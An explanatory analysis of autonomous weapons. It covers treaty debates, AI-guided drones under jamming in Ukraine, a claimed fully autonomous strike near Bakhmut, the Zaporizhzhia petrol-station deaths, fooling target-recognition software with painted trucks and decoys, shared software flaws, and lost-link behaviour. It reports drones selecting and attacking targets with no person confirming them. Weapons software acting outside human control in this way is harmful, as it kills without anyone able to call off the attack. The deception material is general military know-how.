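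Opponents of a binding treaty, including Russia and the United States, argue that existing law suffices. At the September meeting, Russia said humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing reason for extra restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes.

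Opponents of a new ban have a serious argument. A treaty banning attacks that violate distinction, proportionality or precautions would add nothing, because those attacks are already illegal. Banning attacks that satisfy all three rules would take a lawful option away from a country that may need it. For example, existing law lets an army attack a civilian pickup truck while the enemy is using it to carry ammunition. The ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature would rule out using one for that attack, even on a road where only the enemy has driven for months.

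The ICRC openly wants to go beyond existing law in places. It argues that the general rules require judgements that a target profile cannot capture, so armed forces will gradually stretch the rules to fit their weapons. This argument is persuasive for attacks on people, even where all the civilians have left, because there are still wounded and surrendering soldiers at the front. It is less persuasive for the pickup truck, and a commander with good information about the road might reasonably consider the restriction too broad.

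The claim that existing law is enough is also poor guidance for a designer. An engineer can test whether a drone's target profiles include people, whether it stops on time and whether it stays inside its area, but not whether it will comply with proportionality, because that depends on where a commander sends it. If each state may choose its own form of human control, almost any weapon will meet at least one state's requirements. Austria warned in September of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and there are already several.

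Even clear rules would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles or dig up mines, but an army could add people to a drone's target profile with a software update. A treaty would therefore depend heavily on states' own reviews and records, and on their willingness to investigate their own strikes.

The ICRC takes encouragement from the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to in the 1990s, before any army had used the lasers widely. Armies gave up little by accepting that ban, but many of them badly want a weapon that keeps working when it is jammed. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines is probably a better guide to how a ban on such weapons would fare, and the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

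## How much resistance to jamming requires the machine to choose the target?

How badly an army needs drones that choose their own targets depends largely on when jamming cuts the link. If the pilot has already marked a target, terminal guidance is enough. If the link fails before anyone has seen a target, the army must either find a way around the jamming, such as a fibre-optic cable, or let software choose the target.

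Ukraine is the obvious place to look for evidence, because both armies there have flown huge numbers of drones through heavy jamming. But nearly all the figures come from people who make, buy or fly the drones.

In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. That total includes drones lost to gunfire, crashes and flat batteries, so it doesn't show how many were lost to Russian jamming, though people often cite it as a measure of that. Nor does it show how many of the jammed drones better software would have saved. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of flights. The estimate is also out of date, since Ukraine was using more than 200,000 drones a month by 2025.

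### What terminal guidance added

The most useful public figures are in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Kateryna Bondar based the report on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She put the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80% with it, and concluded that the software makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed.

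The rates are not quite consistent with the multiple, because a rise from 20 to 70% is a 3.5-fold increase, while a rise from 10 to 80% is eightfold. Bondar also reported that crews often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That fits the rates fairly well, but it doesn't independently confirm them if it comes from the same interviews.

Interviewees from several military organisations and companies told Bondar that the rates were correct. Some of them sell the software, and she described no trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without it. The skill of the crews could therefore explain part of the difference. Operators told her that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. A rate of 70 to 80% is only 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as the rate those pilots achieve.

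The software was also still rare. In 2024, when Ukraine was building nearly two million drones a year, its forces began buying 10,000 with AI features. The results would overstate the software's benefit if commanders gave the new drones to their best crews, and might understate it if they gave them to beginners.

Bondar's figures do not isolate resistance to jamming either. Pilots of ordinary drones also miss because the picture reaches them two or three seconds late, a hill blocks the signal, or the target is moving. Terminal guidance helps with all of these, so some of the gain would remain without jamming. "Success" is also a fairly loose term here, since the software will probably hit a tank somewhere, but not necessarily where the hit would destroy it.

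The "autonomous navigation" in these figures is mainly what Ukrainian forces call last-mile navigation, which starts once the drone is within sight of its target and the operator has confirmed the target. So the best-known evidence for putting autonomy on board a drone comes from attacks in which a person chose the target.

### Marking the target before the jamming starts

CSIS also reported that the range of recognition software has grown from about 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Bondar gave no error rates for these distances, and a longer range is much less useful if the software often picks out the wrong thing.

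If the ranges are right, they make it easier for people to keep control of the choice of target. The jammers that Russian troops place around a valuable vehicle typically cover a few hundred metres. An operator who can mark the vehicle from a kilometre away can do so before the drone enters the jammed area, and the software then needs no further help from the operator. The same software could choose the vehicle by itself, but jamming of this kind is not a reason to let it.

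Larger jammers can cut a drone's link to its pilot long before a target comes into view. Autonomous navigation can solve this problem, but only if the drone can fly out of the jammed area before the pilot needs to look for a target. With one widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot can set the drone to hold its course through the jamming, then take over again on the other side and begin the search.

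Navigation matters even more for Ukraine's long-range drones, which must cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Onboard computers compare camera images with stored images of the ground. The Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful drone attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route this way, although operators mostly steer the final approach by hand. One operator told CSIS that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan describing the target before each mission.

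| Function | What it gets a drone past | Who picks the target | Public evidence of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous navigation | Lost satellite signals and stretches without a link | A person, before launch or once the link returns | Many successful long-range attacks, but no before-and-after rate |
| Terminal guidance | A link lost during the final approach | A person, usually in flight | From 10–20% to 70–80%, according to interviewees |
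| Machine target selection | A link lost before anyone has seen a target | Software, within limits that people set | No published hit rate |

### A more sceptical view in 2025

Some of the people testing this software were much less impressed. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, concluded that neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using AI drones at scale.

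The institute quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested drones with machine vision for almost two years and still called the technology "raw". He said terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, but crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to use it. The drones had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on small drones could not recognise a target from 500 metres away.

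Russia had similar problems. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The head of another Ukrainian company said Russian troops often placed their jammers along the front rather than beside the target, so crews could lose contact with their drones soon after launch. Terminal guidance does not help when crews lose contact that early.

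CSIS agrees with the Institute for the Study of War on scale, also finding that full autonomy had not reached the battlefield. But the latter cited CSIS among its sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. Their findings on performance differ. Some drones carry much better cameras than others, so a camera on one drone could fail at 500 metres while software on another works at an average of a kilometre. The two results cannot both be typical, though, and neither institute had measured enough drones to say which was.

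Machine vision was weak, so the armies' main response to jamming in 2024 and early 2025 was to buy fibre-optic drones, which have a better link to the operator.

In one reported exception, Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 experimental drones a day, in groups of two to six, that could find and select targets without an operator's authorisation. The institute attributed this report to a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert, but gave no figures for how often the drones hit anything.

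### What had changed by late 2026

Terminal guidance spread quickly after that. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dated its large-scale use to 2025 for short-range quadcopters and to 2026 for "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply routes well behind the front. Axe thought the technology had largely solved the jamming problem that had disillusioned a volunteer drone pilot about 18 months earlier. This is a journalist's judgement rather than a measured hit rate, but it suggests that the manufacturer's complaints of May 2025 are out of date.

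Machine target selection developed more slowly. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews with developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts. The interviewees said that navigation, tracking and terminal guidance were increasingly common, but that nobody had yet combined everything into a reliable weapon that works without a pilot. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that Russian operators still had to decide what the target was. But a drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" said that both sides already had the capability but were not using it widely, and he expected that to change within 18 months.

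One reason for the delay is that the software still fails to spot some targets. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that during tests at the front, it often overlooked targets that good pilots could see. The founder of a German company that works with Ukraine claimed that his model identified Russian targets with over 80% certainty, but he was showing the software's confidence scores, which can be high even when its answers are wrong. If the officer is right, an army that let today's software choose targets would lose some hits because the software overlooked targets, but gain others because it resists jamming.

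Air defence has also kept people involved, at least officially. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described new interceptors that carry out much of an interception themselves. According to Outlook India, the operator still selects the target and orders the attack.

The middle-strike drones are harder to classify. According to the ministry, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, operators fly these drones to an assigned square on the map, where onboard software takes over. The software looks for military equipment, marks a valid target and steers the drone into it. The ministry did not explain whether a person confirms the target after the software marks it.

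That omission matters a great deal because if a person confirms each target, these drones are a very good example of terminal guidance, but if no one does, Ukraine is already regularly letting machines select targets, at distances of up to 200 kilometres. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reported that the government requires a person to take part in identifying and confirming a target, which suggests that someone does confirm each one. But a person can do this in flight only if the drone's communications link works that far behind Russian lines, and planners cannot mark a moving lorry before launch as they would a refinery.

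### The test near Bakhmut

The claim that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers in a test, with no person choosing the targets, comes from one man, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He supplied technology for the test and described it at a press event that Ukraine's embassy organised. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) brought the claim to wide attention on 10 June.

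By his account, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes. They then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode, searched a set area and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target. Nobody could watch the video or intervene. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Crews later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry, according to Glavcom.

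The only firmly established fact is that Kokhanovskyy said this. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) noted that there is no footage of the attack, that Kokhanovskyy was not present and that the defence ministry did not answer questions about it. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss site Watson, wrote that nobody can check Kokhanovskyy's statements independently. Kokhanovskyy dated the test only vaguely, to a Ukrainian counteroffensive two years earlier.

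His claim is plausible, since the necessary software existed by then. But it relies on an inference by the crews of the piloted drones, who saw bodies and a wrecked lorry and concluded that the ten quadcopters were responsible. Artillery or an ordinary drone could have done the same damage at that part of the front. The inspection also cannot support the boast that everything in the area would be dead, because nobody knows what the quadcopters flew past.

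Some writers have since made the claim sound firmer than it is. In UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, the piloted drones found "a couple" of dead soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gave the number as two, but added "if true". By November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) stated the figure of "at least two combatants" as fact.

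If Kokhanovskyy's account is right in every detail, and three of the ten drones killed two soldiers and destroyed the lorry, the success rate would be 30%, about the low end of the range that operators gave CSIS for skilled pilots. This comparison means little, because he did not say how many targets were in the area or whether anyone was jamming it. As UNIAN pointed out, it is unclear how these drones compared with human pilots at choosing and attacking targets.

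Ukraine did not follow up the test with wider use. Kokhanovskyy blamed the defence ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and said officials were discussing with companies whether to relax it. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone unit was not involved in the test, told New Scientist that his crews always keep an operator in control.

Kokhanovskyy's present company, Aero Center, was not involved in the test. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, Aero Center is developing an air defence system in which two people would run a battery of 64 interceptors and an operator would give the final command for each attack. If the system works as planned, it would save most of the labour that armies hope to save through autonomy and still leave the decision to attack to a person.

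### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian strike of 6 July 2026 left much more physical evidence. A small drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city less than 20 kilometres from the front, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. First reports gave two dead and nine injured.

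The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarised it the same day under a headline that called the drone "fully autonomous". Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and specialists who examined wreckage concluded, for several reasons, that operators chose the station and software chose the object.

According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, investigators found small commercial Nvidia computers in the wreckage of Russian drones, but no antennas for remote control. They also found unencrypted pictures of terrain on one of the modules, along with code listing the kinds of object, including propane tanks, that the developers had trained the system to recognise and attack. The newspaper's reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and Nvidia confirmed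 from photographs that the hardware was its own.

The deaths, the collision with the wall and the make of the computers are well established. The absence of antennas is good evidence that nobody was steering. However, Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* pointed out that this would not by itself show that the drone chose its target, because it could have been following a programmed route. The case that the drone chose its target depends mostly on the code.

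Investigators drew their conclusions from debris of this and other attacks, according to Glavcom's *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі*. It is unclear from the published summaries whether the readable code came from the drone that killed three people or from another of the same kind. The drone did not reach any propane tanks, so the experts inferred its target from the code and from where it was heading. In Rzeczpospolita, Bondar said that if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, but The Insider omitted that condition.

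Even if the investigators are right about everything, the strike is weak evidence that a drone must choose its target to get through jamming. A propane tank at a petrol station does not move, so Russian planners could have picked one from a satellite picture and given the drone an image of it to look for. The drone would still have needed no link. Machine selection may have saved the planners some preparation, or they may have wanted to test it.

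Castellanos-Jankiewicz wrote that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But the operators had reportedly also selected the petrol station, which makes their responsibility much clearer than the quotation suggests. A live pilot with the same orders might have missed the wall and hit the tanks, possibly killing more people. But a pilot could also have seen who was there and called off the attack, which nobody could do with this drone.

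### What machine selection could still add

The measured gain, from 10–20% to 70–80%, did not require software to choose the target, because the drones' operators had already confirmed what to hit. Nobody has published a comparable figure for drones that choose their own targets.

The same figures give a rough upper limit on what machine selection could add. If terminal guidance brings the success rate to 75%, 25 flights in every 100 still fail. Software that prevented all those failures would raise the number of successes by a third, compared with a gain of at least 3.5 times from terminal guidance. The real improvement would be smaller, because some of the failures are drones that break or that defenders shoot down.

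This ceiling applies only to the kinds of missions CSIS's interviewees had in mind. Bondar did not say whether their rates included drones that lost contact before reaching the target area, and the rates cannot include attacks that crews never tried because the jamming was too heavy. Machine selection would probably matter most in those cases, especially when a drone is searching for vehicles far beyond any reliable link. The middle-strike campaign might show how much it matters, if Ukraine disclosed how often a person confirms the target and how often the drones hit the right one.

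To answer this question, an armed force would have to record when each drone lost its link, whether anyone had marked a target by then, and what the drone hit. It could then compare similar crews facing similar jamming. It would have to count hits on wrong targets separately.

Ukraine collects terabytes of drone footage every day, but the flights that would answer this question leave the least evidence. A drone that attacks without a link to its operator sends back no video, and the explosion usually destroys anything it recorded on board.

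## Does removing the operator make a weapon harder to defeat?

Jamming is only one way to stop a drone. An adversary who gains nothing by jamming will look for another weakness. A drone that attacks without an operator still has plenty, because it has to navigate, detect the target with its sensors and recognise it correctly.

A piloted drone has most of the same weaknesses as an autonomous one, since its camera works no better in fog and its parts come from the same factories. But a pilot may notice when something looks wrong. Removing the pilot eliminates the control link as a weakness but makes the drone more dependent on its other systems.

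| What the drone relies on | What can go wrong | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Control link | Jamming, a hill, a broken cable | The operator can no longer steer or call off the attack |
| Sensors | Fog, snow, darkness, concealment | The drone misses the target or picks up only part of it |
| Recognition software | Unfamiliar appearance, decoys, deliberate deception | The drone ignores a real target or attacks the wrong thing |
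| Navigation references | A lost or false position | The drone searches the wrong place |
| Training data | Gaps, old pictures, wrong or planted labels | Every drone trained on the data has the same blind spot |
| Supply chain | Shortages, faulty parts, tampered code | Production stops, or a whole batch misbehaves |

A false position can weaken human control as well as accuracy. Commanders who exercise judgment before launch rely on limits on where a weapon may search. A drone that has accepted a false position can leave its permitted area while its log shows it inside.

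Supplies can fail without sabotage. According to CSIS, China has banned the sale of key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine, and a drone that recognises targets needs a more capable computer than one that only relays video.

### Striped trucks and dummy soldiers

In 2026 Russian forces in Ukraine began painting military trucks in bold black and white patterns. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* linked the paint to Ukraine's middle-strike campaign against Russian supply vehicles. Recognition software learns from labelled pictures to associate colours, textures and shapes with each label. A person can still recognise a painted truck, but Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, explained that the software may not, because the truck no longer looks like the pictures it learned from.

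Researchers have known about this brittleness for years. In 2017 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle whose shell pattern led software to label it a rifle, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation of an article from The Economist.

It is unclear how well the paint works in the field. Humphreys and Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, based their reasoning on how such software learns rather than on records of attacks. Russian troops evidently think the paint is worth the trouble, but soldiers under attack will try many things that may not help.

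The obvious response is to make the software less strict about what counts as a truck. The danger, as De Cubber pointed out, is that software trained to recognise military buses may also pick out school buses. The roads in the middle-strike campaign carry both civilian and military traffic, and a target profile wide enough to cover trucks in unfamiliar paint will probably cover more civilian trucks too. A countermeasure meant to make drones miss could therefore lead the attacker to make changes that kill civilians.

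Decoys work by giving the software something it recognises too easily. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Russian troops were putting mannequins in trenches, and that AI could mistake one for a real soldier.

A good decoy can cancel much of what a drone gains by resisting jamming. Suppose a drone hits whatever it attacks 75 times in 100, the middle of the range that CSIS gave for terminal guidance. If half the apparent tanks are decoys and the software cannot tell the difference, only 37 or 38 of those 100 flights will hit a real tank. An army that relied on the drones' own recognition results would still record 75 successes. A live link to a pilot would recover only part of the loss, because decoys fool pilots too.

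### Retraining against new disguises

Developers reply that software can detect deception that fools people. CSIS reported that it counters decoys and camouflage because it isn't subject to fatigue and can pick up small differences that an observer might miss. Thermal cameras also help. One American reconnaissance drone in Ukraine carries one that can show whether a vehicle was recently running or has been abandoned, so decoy makers have to imitate a vehicle's heat as well as its appearance.

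Ukraine is unusually well placed to train such software because its defence ministry has built a large collection of labelled battlefield pictures and lets approved companies use parts of it. The ministry tests the companies' software on separate pictures, which can show the same tank in different colours, under camouflage or half hidden in bushes. Developers retrain their software often as Russian disguises change.

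But CSIS also listed decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for target recognition, because they confuse both software and operators. It found that the software works well in controlled settings but less well in the disorder of combat. These findings are compatible, since software may beat a tired soldier at spotting a small, blurred tank of a familiar kind but do worse than the same soldier at spotting one disguised in a new way. Like CSIS's success rates, these findings rest largely on interviews.

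Combat footage offers little support for the developers' claim. The Institute for the Study of War noted that videos showed Russia's Lancet drones hitting some artillery and rocket launchers, but did not show them attacking camouflaged targets. That assessment dates from the war's earlier years, and armies choose which videos to release.

The answer depends largely on how quickly each side can adapt. Humphreys thought developers would need thousands of pictures of painted vehicles to retrain the software, after which the Russians could change the pattern. They may have started already, since RFE/RL described a truck with swirls instead of stripes. The only public figure for how long adapting takes comes from Ukraine's network of microphones that listen for incoming aircraft. Its developers need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone before they update every station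 remotely.

If retraining a drone also took a week and the Russians repainted their trucks every two weeks, the software would be out of date half the time, or about a quarter of the time if they repainted monthly. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology body, said the Russians were adapting but Ukraine was adapting faster, according to Infobae. He may be right, though his organisation promotes this technology and he gave no details to RFE/RL.

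A human operator can recognise a striped truck that the software misses, because people do not need thousands of pictures to learn what one looks like. The Brave1 spokesman also said that a human always authorises drone strikes. If so, Ukraine's own middle-strike drones still have this protection, provided the operator can choose an object the software has failed to mark.

### Laboratory tests

The most relevant recent test comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works for the defence ministry. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained recognition software on 360 pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They then tested it on seven of those types, using 190 pictures without camouflage and 303 with it.

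The software's average score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100. The score measures both how accurately the software names vehicles and how precisely it locates them in the picture, so it is not the percentage of vehicles recognised. The team repeated the training three times and the results varied by only about two or three points, so the fall is much too large to be chance.

The researchers then added artificial pictures of camouflaged vehicles to the training data, and the score rose to 69.9. Retraining recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost, or 44%, with no loss on ordinary pictures. Developers could therefore start preparing for a disguise before they have many photographs of it. For one kind of camouflage, the retrained software scored slightly lower than before, at 70.9 against 75.4, although that difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

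These numbers probably do not carry over to drones in combat. Most of the pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicle was easy to see and the hard part was telling similar types apart. A drone films from above, at a distance and while moving, often with a cheap camera, and may have trouble finding the vehicle at all. The test set was also small, and the team used only one recognition program. On the other hand, Ukrainian developers have far more than 360 pictures to train on.

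The test may also be stricter than some attacks require. Mistaking one enemy tank for another does not matter if every vehicle on the road belongs to the enemy. But the seven types included a Russian tank and several Western armoured vehicles, so where both sides have vehicles nearby, confusing two types could mean firing on a friendly crew.

Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, found that an existing collection of drone pictures left out many real conditions. They made four new versions of it, in greyscale, thermal vision, night vision and with the view obscured. This work is closer to a drone's task, but an altered picture may differ a good deal from one taken on a real night flight. *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a defence against deliberate deception of aerial recognition software, describes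 such defences as understudied and training pictures as scarce.

Armed forces test their weapons against countermeasures, as the American directive requires, but seldom publish the results. The public evidence suggests only that a high score on familiar pictures is a poor guide to how well software will perform against a disguise. Nobody outside the military can say how much a disguise would reduce a particular weapon's accuracy.

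### Wrong without any warning

When jamming cuts a link, the pilot knows at once because the picture freezes. Recognition failures are much harder to notice because the software still produces an answer. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, describes a 2015 experiment in which researchers gave image software pictures that people would call static or wavy lines. The software labelled them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence.

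Software has improved greatly since 2015, and a picture of static is unlikely on a battlefield, but high confidence still doesn't prove that the software is right. A designer can make a drone hold fire when the software's confidence is low. This helps when the picture is blurred, but not when the software has high confidence that a decoy is a tank.

The army may not learn of the mistake afterwards either. Investigators recovered code from Russian wreckage after the attack in Zaporizhzhia, and an army can send another drone to look at the damage, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz went too far in arguing that nobody can verify what a jammed drone saw or targeted, even after the strike. But both checks take time, and often nobody does either. Meanwhile, the army may launch many more drones with the same fault.

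### A hundred weapons with one flaw

Suppose 100 operators each judge one target, with a 2% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, they will make about two mistakes in total, and the chance of ten or more is roughly one in 30,000.

Suppose 100 weapons running the same software replace the operators, and the software also gets 2% of its targets wrong in testing. If the errors have unrelated causes, such as a passing cloud, the result will be much the same. But if they all come from one flaw, such as a failure to recognise a certain kind of vehicle in snow, the weapons will make almost no mistakes on most days, and on a snowy day all 100 may make the same one.

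The average error rate is the same in both cases, so the army cannot tell from the average alone which kind of weapon it has bought. The second kind is much worse against an adversary because, unlike snow, which falls by chance, an enemy who discovers a flaw can choose to exploit it on the day of an important attack and against every weapon at once.

Scharre made this the centre of his argument about operational risk. He granted that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but he worried about how much damage it could do before anyone corrected it. That damage depends on the weapon's warhead, speed, range, ammunition and time in the air. Because identical weapons are likely to share any software flaw, he wanted armed forces to add up the possible damage from all the weapons of one type in use at the same time. People vary more, so thousands of them are extremely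 unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

He compared four weapons that seek out enemy radars. He supposed that all four used the same recognition software and that the software began to misidentify friendly or civilian objects as targets.

| Weapon | Who picks the radar | Likely damage before someone intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile that flies for about four and a half minutes | A person, before launch | One wrong hit, close to the intended target |
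| Munition that searches for more than two and a half hours | Software | One wrong hit for each munition already in the air |
| Reusable drone that asks for approval | A person, during the flight | One wrong hit, after which the operator can stop |
| Reusable drone that does not ask | Software | Wrong hits until it runs out of ammunition |

A shared flaw can disable many systems at once without any enemy involvement. When eight American F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Scharre wrote that the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Nobody had found the problem in testing, even though the date line's location was well known.

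Operators are less independent than the calculation assumes. If headquarters gives 100 pilots the same wrong map, many of them may attack the same wrong building. Weapons can be less alike than the calculation assumes, because they approach from different angles and in different light. An army could also divide 100 weapons equally among five separately developed programs, so that a flaw in one program would affect only 20 weapons.

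Ukraine has moved partly in this direction, perhaps without intending to. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers prefer many small, specialised models to one large one, mainly because small models are more accurate for particular tasks and run on cheap chips. However, companies can train their models on selections from the same ministry collection, and many build on the same open-source software. If the collection has no pictures of a new disguise, several programs that look independent may all miss it. Keeping five programs up to date also takes more work than updating one, at a time when developers are already racing to retrain them.

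Scharre wrote when autonomous weapons hardly existed. Others have since turned his concern into an argument from military self-interest. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* argues that autonomous weapons could kill friendly troops faster than anyone could intervene, which gives armed forces their own reason to keep people in the chain of decisions. Senator Gallego has similarly warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing American soldiers. The argument still rests on reasoning and evidence from older systems. Few of the drones in Ukraine have chosen their own targets, so the war has not yet seriously tested it.

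### Fooling the operator as well

People are easy to deceive too. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalled that his first task at a command post in Pokrovsk, in January 2025, was to make a fake radio call for the Russians who were listening in. Armed forces now want machines to help deceive the enemy. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reported that deception was becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the US Army's new concept of operations.

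A person in the chain is still useful if different things fool the person and the software. If a decoy fools each of them three times in ten, and their errors are independent, it will fool both only nine times in 100. The adversary then needs a disguise that works on both, which striped paint does not.

This protection also makes the drone miss more real targets. If the software and the operator each independently recognise eight real tanks out of ten, and the drone attacks only when both agree, it will attack 64 tanks out of every 100. An operator who can also pick targets that the software has missed would prevent many of these misses. The operator helps less if shown only a small picture that the software has cropped and labelled, because the two are then likely to make the same mistakes.

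During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot, an American air defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft, a Tornado and an F-18. These were two of the Patriot's only 11 engagements, or 18%, in a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Human operators were in the loop both times and failed to prevent either mistake, but Scharre argued that they then stopped the system from making more. He thought a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more friendly aircraft, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

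Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, did catch an error in time. He was on duty on 26 September 1983 when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov thought a real first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. That false alarm was an accident, but a person could use the same common sense to defeat a deliberate trick. Scharre gave the example of a soldier who receives the coordinates of his own base as a target and dismisses them as a mistake.

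An operator is a much better safeguard during the search than during the final dive. Petrov had minutes to think and knew a good deal about how a nuclear war would probably begin. A drone operator with three seconds of blurred video in the dive has neither advantage, and an adversary might also try to send false pictures or commands over the link.

An adversary can still deceive people after the operator is removed. A commander still decides where to send an autonomous drone, based on scouts, photographs and intercepted messages. If a fake radio call persuades the commander that enemy tanks are gathering in a village, the drone will search that village, and no operator will be watching to intervene if it mistakes a row of tractors for tanks.

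## What should a weapon do when its link fails, and when it returns?

Many drones have an operator for part of a flight and lose the control link before they attack. Their designers have to decide in advance what the drone does next. There are three basic lost-link behaviours:

1. Abort: the drone breaks off the attack, then flies home, lands or waits for the link to return.
2. Continue: the drone attacks the target that a person chose before the link failed.
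3. Select: the drone looks for a new target within limits that people set before launch.

A designer can combine different responses to a lost link. A drone might abort if the link fails during the search, but continue if the operator has already marked a target. A designer who does not let drones select their own targets has to accept that drones that lose their links before a target is marked will not attack. Aborting also carries some risk, because a one-way drone that aborts still has to come down somewhere with its warhead.

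Designers have to build the chosen behaviour into the software, because an operator who has lost contact with a weapon cannot control it by following operating procedures. Some of the weapons Just Security described are semi-autonomous only because of such procedures.

### What American policy used to forbid

The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, from 2012, covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms such as drones. If communications failed or degraded, the directive did not allow such a weapon to "autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could therefore either abort or continue against the targets already selected.

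The rule always had exceptions. Three senior officials could approve a weapon that did not comply with it, and it did not cover weapons that they had approved as autonomous.

The Department of Defense left the sentence out of the 2023 edition. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the rewrite, called the new edition "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). A later Breaking Defense article also found no major new limitations in it.

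The drafters may have thought the sentence was redundant. A drone that picks new targets after losing its link is an autonomous weapon in that mode, so it normally needs the senior reviews anyway, and its designer has to meet much the same requirements as before.

But the old sentence was easier to test. An engineer could cut the link in a trial and see whether the drone attacked anything new. The 2023 definition depends on what a weapon is "intended" to engage, which no trial can show. The old sentence also expressly covered degraded links, when an operator may see too little to judge the target. The Pentagon could restore it without adding much work, since designers of semi-autonomous weapons should already be meeting its requirement.

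The 2023 edition is stricter in one respect. Its clause on when a weapon must end an attack covers area as well as time, while the 2012 version mentioned only time.

### One hundred launches

A calculation with invented inputs illustrates what is at stake in the choice. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and 60 lose their links before attacking. Of the 40 that stay connected, 70% hit their targets and 1% make a wrong strike, hitting something their users never meant to attack. That gives 28 hits and 0.4 wrong strikes.

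The other 60 drones add nothing if they abort. If they continue, 50% hit and 3% strike wrongly, which adds 30 hits and 1.8 wrong strikes. If they select new targets, 55% hit and 8% strike wrongly, which adds 33 hits and 4.8 wrong strikes. Suppose instead that the targets move, so that only 20% of the drones that continue hit, while every other rate stays the same.

| Lost-link behaviour | Total hits, stationary targets | Total hits, moving targets | Total wrong strikes |
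|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | 28 | 28 | 0.4 |
| Continue | 58 | 40 | 2.2 |
| Select | 61 | 61 | 5.2 |

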